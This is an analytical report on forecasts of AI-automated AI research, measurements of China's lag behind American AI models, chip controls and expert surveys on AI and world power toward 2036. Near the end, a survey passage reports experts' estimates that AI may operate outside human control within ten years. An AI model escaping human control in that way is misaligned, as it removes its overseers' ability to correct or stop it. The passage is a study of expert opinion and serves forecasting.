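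The main measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

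Much also depends on models that the public can't use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models rule that explanation out, in his view. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

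METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It saw no clear sign of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

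Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

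### How productive the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress and only algorithmic progress has sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace, because computing power is still contributing at its old rate. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

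Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their working speed does not double the rate of discovery. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labour and experiments matter equally, which gives

speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithms)²

For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. One forecaster raises this to about ten times as fast, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

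Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model gave a similar figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model. The agreement is limited evidence, because the employees were answering informal polls and the square in Cotra's formula is an assumption. If labour matters more than experiments, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

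Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

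Both statements could be true. If AI doubled the speed of Google's researchers, Cotra's formula implies that algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and total progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. An index could easily be too noisy to show an increase that small. AI might also be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so that progress looks steady but would have slowed without AI. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October figures are the better evidence about Google.

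As of late 2026, the evidence supports a substantial speed-up of uncertain size at one company and little measurable speed-up at another. The effect on an American lead would depend on whether Chinese labs speed up too.

### How a speed-up becomes a date

Lifland and colleagues built their November forecast mainly on METR's assessment. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, they estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They forecast two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

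The forecasters all now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They reached the new date by several routes.

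| What they extrapolated | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research uplift from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
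| Their full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's analysis of it. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The full model is especially sensitive to the speed-up, and its dates moved later when the forecasters also required it to match a much smaller value of 1.2 in May 2026. In a typical case, the model also assumes that the best AI of September 2026 had the research taste of a median human researcher. METR's staff might dispute that, since they found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

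Three months earlier, even the fastest version of the AI Futures model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Its builders take this as a sign that the model was too slow, but the measurement might also be too high. The builders published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI automating coding and then becoming superintelligent in 2027. By the end of that year the group had moved superintelligence to 2034 and Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Within another year the group had returned to 2027 for automated research. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence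 changes, but planners can't base a ten-year programme on a date that moves this much from one budget to the next.

OpenAI aims, in the same period, to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This is a company's goal, not a probability, but it shows that the AI Futures Project is not the only group that takes such dates seriously.

### Why one forecast gives 2027 and another 2050

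The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, about a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports a median forecast of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

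Definitions explain part of the gap from 2027. The Superhuman AI Researcher has to master only one profession, while the panel's AI has to master every desk job, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. Differences in wording can have a large effect on forecasts. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 experts, whose combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, as Rendall and colleagues note. For automating all occupations, the same survey's 50% date was 2116. An AI that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of that difference must come from how people respond to the question.

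But differences in definition explain little of the gap between the panel's forecast and the one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. An AI that beat the top experts at virtually everything would also beat 90th-percentile professionals in most desk jobs, yet Lifland and his colleagues expect the harder milestone sooner than the panel expects the easier one.

The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the panel's medians are conditional on the AI arriving this century. Removing either condition would move the dates later.

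The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, about half a year before METR's assessment, so the panel might give earlier dates now. If the experts halved their expected wait in response, from 24 years to 12, their median would move to 2038, still about ten years after the date by which the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds. The polling date may therefore account for several years of the gap, possibly more than ten, but probably not all of it.

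The remaining disagreement is large, and it concerns how quickly other abilities would follow once AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to produce AI that can do nearly everything else, perhaps within months. On that view, the choice of milestone hardly matters, because the milestones all arrive close together. A forecaster who expects each profession to present its own difficulties could accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still give 2050 for the panel's milestone.

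*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives dates in between, concluding that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It combines expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, then checks whether shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms would rule out early dates. Its definition requires AI to match people at most economically useful cognitive work, which is easier to meet than the panel's "every". Its evidence ends in November 2025.

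In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) reject the choice between imminent superintelligence and business as usual. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They therefore urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

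METR's tests of judgement fit their account of the chasm. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him, though he thought much more work was needed. If later models started to design evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use, that would be evidence against this part of the argument.

The argument about organisations could hold even if AI automated AI research in 2027. Armed forces would still have to buy equipment and retrain people afterwards, so the military balance in 2036 might be much the same. The AI Futures Project would reply that superintelligent AI could do much of the reorganising itself, but no one has yet observed this.

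### What a wide spread means for 2036

A planner who can't tell which camp is right has to combine their forecasts. Suppose she gives equal weight to a fast view and a slow view of when AI will outperform professionals at nearly all desk work. The percentages below are invented, but they roughly match the two camps' forecasts.

| When the AI arrives | Fast view | Slow view | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
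| By the end of 2028 | 80% | 2% | 41% |
| 2029 to 2036 | 15% | 18% | 16.5% |
| After 2036, or never | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |

If she spreads the middle row's probability evenly over its eight years, her median falls in 2033. But she thinks the AI will most likely arrive either within about two years or after 2036. A colleague who heard only "2033" would prepare for the least likely of the three cases.

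The fast view matters even if she finds it unconvincing. If she gives it a weight of only one quarter, her median arrival date moves beyond 2036, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is still about 22%.

The early dates matter even more once a forecaster allows for the time it takes to turn AI into military power. If a state needs five years to do this, only AI that arrives by the end of 2031 can affect the balance in 2036. The equal mixture puts the chance of arrival by then at about 47%, with 41 percentage points coming from the period before 2029.

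## Measurements of the gap between the United States and China

If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, an American company will probably have it first, because American companies make the strongest models today. It is harder to tell how long China would then need to catch up. During 2026, analysts looking at much the same models estimated China's lag at anywhere from a couple of weeks to 12 months.

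### Points and months

Some analysts compare the two countries' best scores on a single date. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and calls the gap "effectively closed". The scores come from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

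Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two models' ratings matters. A difference of 39 points predicts that voters will prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure is close to meaningless, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the American lead to 1.6% without changing any prediction.

Bloomberg Intelligence found a similar gap of 3% in autumn 2026 on another test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. The gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

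Other analysts measure the gap in time, because a percentage doesn't show how long China needs to catch up. They take a Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, using the formula

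chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The DeepSeek model came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

Several of the newest estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the average lag on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. These figures are only a rough substitute for the gap between the countries, though people often read them that way because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, is open-weight but American, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

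### Two models, two answers

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language, not public) | 60% | 44% |
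| CAISI's overall rating | 999 | 800 |

The estimated gap depends on which tests are used. On the science questions alone, DeepSeek's model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old at the time, so China would appear to be two months behind. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied the same gap. On CAISI's overall rating, however, DeepSeek's model had only reached the level of GPT-5, which came out about six months before Claude Opus 4.6, making the gap about eight months.

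Part of the explanation is that strong models have little room left to improve on the easier tests. A 200-point lead on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves 90% of the tasks on an easy test, its odds are 9 to 1, so the stronger model's are 27 to 1 and it solves 96%, a gap of six percentage points. On a hard test where the weaker model solves 44%, the same lead means the stronger one solves 70%, a gap of 26 percentage points.

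Many tests reach this stage quickly. Stanford HAI notes that models now take only months to master tests that were meant to last for years. Some tests also contain many faulty questions. One review found rates from 2% to 42%. A one-point gap between two models near the top may therefore reflect only which faulty answers they happened to match.

A ceiling can't explain everything in the table, because DeepSeek was slightly ahead in mathematics. It also scored higher on FrontierScience, 74% to 72%, where both models had plenty of room to improve. DeepSeek may be better at mathematics and science than at other things, or its developers may have trained it, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* gives some support to the second explanation. Across 17 benchmarks, it found that open models were eight to ten months behind on the private ones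 and four to six months behind on the public ones.

CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. Unlike DeepSeek, however, CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the scores, which makes the eight-month figure harder to dismiss as cherry-picking.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese lab finishes and releases an equally capable one in October. The public lag is three months, but the real lag is nine. If the Chinese lab had finished its model in August and held it until October, the real lag would be seven months.

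Edwards and Emberson think their four-month estimate probably understates the gap because the leading closed labs sometimes don't release their best models. The error could be large in late 2026, when American labs have internal models well ahead of their public ones. Nobody outside the companies can correct for it without knowing how long labs in both countries wait before releasing their models.

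A lab could go through an intelligence explosion using only unreleased models, whose answers a rival can't copy.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the gap harder to interpret. A Chinese lab that trains on Claude's outputs can score close to Claude without being able to make the next advance on its own, so its score partly reflects American research.

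On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The White House had made similar accusations in July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. In response, 235 companies, eventually including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article on Chinese models in business.

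Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Developers everywhere use distillation, as the officials say, and it isn't illegal in itself. But American companies complain that it breaks their terms of service. Using a common technique on a competitor's model without permission can still break a contract, so the officials' defence doesn't refute the accusation. The labs' denial would refute it if true, but outsiders can't inspect the labs' training data to check.

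Forecasters most need to know how much of China's progress depends on distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and neither they nor the official offered a measurement.

In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). It did worse in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that it got about halfway through a simulated attack on a company network, on average, while the best American models nearly finished. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's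 answers, might explain the difference. American companies put safeguards on their public models to stop them from helping with such attacks, so a rival would find few good answers to copy. But the same pattern would appear if a lab had simply given less attention to cybersecurity.

### Chips, money, people and power

Test scores are a better measure of today's models than chips, money, researchers and electricity are, but today's models will be obsolete long before 2036. Those resources may be a better guide to who can build good models in ten years.

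The American lead is largest in computing power. The United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to figures Segal cites. Both countries have added a great deal of computing capacity since then.

American companies also design better chips. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, which can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, with Nvidia's Rubin R200, which can do 50 quadrillion. On that measure, China would need 25 Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia. Rubin's memory is only about five times as fast, so five Huawei chips might be enough for work that depends mainly on moving data. China's position therefore depends heavily on how many chips it can produce, which a comparison of each country's best chip doesn't measure.

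The United States also leads in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion to China's $12.4 billion, according to daily.dev's summary of the 2026 AI Index. This 23-fold difference exaggerates the American lead because the Chinese state pays for much of the country's technology. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Beijing spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. That averages $90 billion a year, about seven times China's private AI investment, although only part of it went to AI.

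China looks stronger in AI talent. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that around 37% of top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, and that Chinese researchers could outnumber American-based ones two to one by 2028 if the ten-year trend continues. Qian gives this advantage less weight in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much. But The Next Web reports that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The two findings are compatible if researchers who came earlier are staying and fewer are following them.

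China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that electricity is no help without chips. The larger supply does let China make more use of inefficient chips.

Qian asks whether the United States could safely slow AI development for a while. Spare electricity and young engineers probably don't matter much over such a short period, but they could matter a lot over ten years, especially if China learns to make good chips in large numbers.

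Adoption figures conflict because they cover different users. On OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many models, models from Chinese labs produced 73% of the text in the latest week as of 3 December 2026, and those from American labs 19%. Developers there can easily switch to whichever model is cheapest. Yet American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Neither figure covers factories, ministries or armies, where adoption would matter most to the balance of power.

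### Is the gap widening or closing?

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that until July 2026, American officials and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out and ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called "China has caught up in frontier AI". By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth.

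Such swings are normal. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model on 1 July that equals an American one from 1 April, and releases nothing else until October. The lag is three months on the day of release and six months by the end of September, even though neither country has changed pace. Analysts tend to write about the gap just after an impressive Chinese release, when it is smallest.

Trend lines are not much more reliable. In June 2026, the company Doubleword fitted a line to the shrinking lag of open models in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). The line reached zero around 3 December, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that same day, using a different index.

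Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, fitted curves to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the results as of 1 September: open models were 4.4 months behind, and their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. Closed models were therefore ahead by 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings. If both rates continued, open models would draw level after

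0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) = 10.7 months

or in the summer of 2027. But with METR's own figure of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, in place of 5.5, open models need about three and a half years and draw level in 2030. A forecaster shouldn't put much weight on a date that moves so far when one uncertain input changes by five weeks.

Results for particular skills tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes one for cybersecurity.

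| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, by task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
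| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 2026 | 93 days |

Most of the apparent narrowing of the gap from the top of the table to the bottom comes from changes in what people measured. Repeated measurements are better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and later four to seven months behind, The Decoder reports, but CAISI found that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening.

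The case that the gap is widening became stronger in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware, which expects the lag to reach as much as nine months. In July the gap between the leading models had been about three points, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. An 18-point gap is also compatible with Raschka's figure of 93 days if American models improved very quickly in the autumn, as the leader's systems do in Gan's model.

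In late 2026, publicly released Chinese models probably lag American ones by three or four months on broad public tests and six to eight months on harder or private ones, with no steady trend since early 2025. The lag behind unreleased American models is longer by an unknown amount.

### Chinese assessments

Chinese state media prefer to express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record, and that more Chinese developers were starting to match DeepSeek's advances. Bloomberg Intelligence gives the same figure, so China Daily's is unlikely to be independent evidence.

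Other Chinese writers object to the purpose of American measurements. Editors at the Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng translated a CNAS report that puts China three to 12 months behind the United States and warns about the military uses of Chinese AI. In their introduction, in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), they call China one of the world's leaders in AI. They describe the report as a product of confrontational thinking, meant to persuade Washington to hold China back, and urge readers to treat it critically.

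Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) that the United States still has a large lead in overall national power, but he expects that lead to be much smaller by 2035. He thinks both countries may by then be far ahead of all others in digital technology. He gives no figure for the gap between the two countries in AI, and he bases his forecast more on American politics and alliances than on the quality of AI models.

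### Chip controls in forecasts for 2028 and 2036

A forecaster has to predict both whether American export controls on chips will last and what effect they will have, and the answers may be quite different for 2028 and 2036.

Chip controls can have an effect within months. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu then delayed its releases because it had less access to chips, while data centres in the region had spare capacity. Over the same period, American labs strengthened their defences against distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

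China has no quick substitute for American chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. They can train models on Chinese chips, but doing so costs more. For a 2028 forecast, the main uncertainty about export controls is therefore how strictly the United States will enforce them.

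Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that strict controls last until the end of 2028. She gives the United States a 30% chance of being more than a year ahead at that point if they do, and 10% if they don't. Her overall forecast is

0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.24, or 24%.

If Washington announced tomorrow that it was lifting the controls for good, she should cut that to 10%.

A 2036 horizon gives China much more time to build its own chips than a 2028 one. In May 2025 the United States had five times as much AI computing power as China. If the American total doubled every year from then on, China's would have to multiply by 3.1 each year to match it by the end of 2028, which is hard to imagine under strict controls. To match it by the end of 2036, China's would have to multiply by 2.3 each year, only slightly faster than America's.

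The controls may encourage that growth. Robert Lea, the analyst behind Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, says that Chinese companies are building alternatives to American chips and getting more out of the hardware they have. Controls that hold China back until 2030 might therefore leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2036 than it would otherwise have had. China could also retaliate, since Nvidia depends on minerals whose supply China dominates. New American presidential terms begin in 2029 and 2033, so the controls in force in 2036 may be very different from today's. A forecaster can be fairly sure that stricter controls would help the American lead in 2028, but it is uncertain whether they would help or hurt it in 2036.

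## Expert surveys about 2035 and 2036

Four surveys since 2023 have covered AI and world power over roughly the next ten years. None gives a date or a probability for a decisive advantage, though some cover closely related questions.

### The closest questions

CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* is the questionnaire for the survey Brandt and Segal ran in spring 2026. Aylward and colleagues had surveyed geostrategists for the Atlantic Council a few months earlier. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American officials and specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares the views of AI researchers and American voters, using the oldest of these surveys, from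 October 2023.

| Survey | Closest question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | What will the frontier of AI look like by 2035? | One of several descriptions, including US dominance with China "significantly behind" |
| Aylward and colleagues | Will one country dominate the world in 2036, or will several compete? | One of several options |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Will AI raise or lower the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | One of several options |
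| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | How likely is it that a strategic advantage in AI will cause a global power imbalance that favours authoritarianism? | A percentage from 0 to 100 |

The American dominance option in CFR's survey describes a lead in AI, so a respondent could choose it and still doubt that the lead would let the United States force anything on China. In their article, Brandt and Segal don't discuss how many respondents chose it.

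Only Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for a probability, and the answers are hard to interpret. The question covered only an imbalance that favours authoritarianism, so someone certain that the United States would gain an overwhelming advantage could have answered 0%. Its time frame was "the next decade or two", so a respondent who saw a 10% chance by 2033 and a 30% chance by 2043 could have given either number. The slider started at zero, which may have pulled some answers down.

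For that survey, the researchers emailed 8,000 people who had written machine-learning papers, and 120 of them (1.5%) agreed to take part as experts. Their average age was 32, and they knew how to build AI but had no particular knowledge of military power. Across the survey's 18 risks, the voters estimated both likelihood and harm to be higher than the experts did. Both groups answered less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly a record of what people thought in 2023.

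### A few builders or dozens

For CFR's more recent survey, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, though only 237 people answered every section. The main question was how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, the most advanced AI of the time, by 2035. Respondents answered on a slider that ran from 0 (two or three actors) to 100 (dozens).

Brandt and Segal report that 46% of respondents expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% gave an answer between 40 and 60, compared with the roughly 20% expected if answers had been spread evenly along the scale. Most respondents chose a side despite their low confidence.

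If only the United States and China could build frontier AI, that world would count as concentrated whether the two were equally advanced or one was years ahead, so neither side of the scale corresponds to an American advantage.

Brandt and Segal think the experts may disagree about whether scaling laws will hold. If AI keeps improving mainly through more data and computing power, few actors will be able to afford the best models. Brandt and Segal also suggest that respondents understood diffusion differently. This is likely, since the questionnaire leaves unclear whether an "actor" is a country or a company. As a result, two respondents who expect the same future could give opposite answers. One who counts countries might say that two actors are at or near the frontier today, while one who counts companies would include several American labs and several Chinese ones.

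### Why the average misleads

Suppose 46 people answer 20 on this scale and 54 answer 80. The average is

0.46 × 20 + 0.54 × 80 = 52.4

which looks like a forecast of a moderate number of builders, perhaps ten. Nobody in the group expects that. The median is no better. It is 80, but if five people changed their minds it would fall to 20, while the average would move by only three points.

If only two or three actors can build frontier AI, governments can negotiate with each one and guard its models, but if dozens can, governments need defences that work whoever has the technology. A plan designed for ten builders might suit neither case, so a planner would do better to prepare for both.

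On CFR's other slider, experts rated how coherent or fragmented international rules for AI would be by 2035. Their answers formed a single group, so the average is a reasonable summary. On a scale where 100 means full coherence, the average was 32 and the median 29, and more than 80% of respondents answered below 50. CFR later described the experts as "nearly unanimous that no one is steering", which slightly overstates their agreement.

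Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found that answers clustered at the low and high ends when they asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili's summary at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. Some respondents were, but at least half put the chance at 33% or less.

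### Age, and events that would change the answer

Older respondents to CFR's survey were much less likely to expect concentration.

| Age | Respondents | Share expecting concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

About 57% of respondents aged 35 to 64 expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion exists only because so many respondents were 65 or older. Brandt and Segal don't explain the age difference. Younger experts might follow AI more closely, or older ones might remember other technologies that began with a few owners and then spread. Even in a random sample of 362 people, a split of 46% to 54% would be too close to show which view was more common.

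CFR also asked how certain events within three years would change these estimates. More than 60% said concentration would increase if a government nationalised a leading lab or if there was a serious AI accident. More than 65% said diffusion would increase if a developer released an open model as good as the best closed ones, or if a group of developing countries built shared computing capacity and trained their own frontier models. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate capabilities, perhaps because both governments would invest more and guard their advances more closely.

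Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43% expected a binding treaty to have the same effect. They suggest these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which aimed to limit the number of countries with the weapons. Most respondents thought large protests against AI would make little difference.

These answers are more useful to a planner than the 46% and 54%, because she can watch for the events and revise her forecast when one occurs. One of the events has nearly happened, because the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed ones. If the respondents meant what they said, more of them should now expect diffusion. It is unclear how many more, because they gave only the direction and rough strength of each effect.

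Vague answers are a bigger problem when the question is about war. Brandt and Segal report that respondents thought military AI would make great-power conflict more likely by 2035, through loss of control over autonomous weapons, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. But "more likely" could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 40%, and a government would respond very differently to each.

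### AGI without a dominant power

The Atlantic Council ran its survey from 14 November to 5 December 2025. Of the 447 respondents, 58% expected AGI by 2036. That isn't the same as a 58% chance of AGI. Suppose the 58% who said yes each thought AGI 55% likely, and everyone else thought it 10% likely. The average probability would be

0.58 × 55% + 0.42 × 10% = 36%.

If the first group thought it 95% likely and the second 45%, the average would be 74%. The published figure fits both cases.

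The survey does contain some evidence about the dominance doctrine. In it, 7% of respondents expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 4% expected China to be. Even if all of them were among the 58% who expected AGI, at least 47% of the panel expected AGI but no dominant power. That is about four in five of those who expected AGI.

Most of these experts therefore don't think human-level AI by 2036 will put one country in charge of the world by then. Some may expect it to arrive too late in the decade to matter. Their answers are also compatible with a smaller American advantage over China. They were nearly evenly divided on who would lead in technological innovation, with 47% choosing the United States and 44% China.

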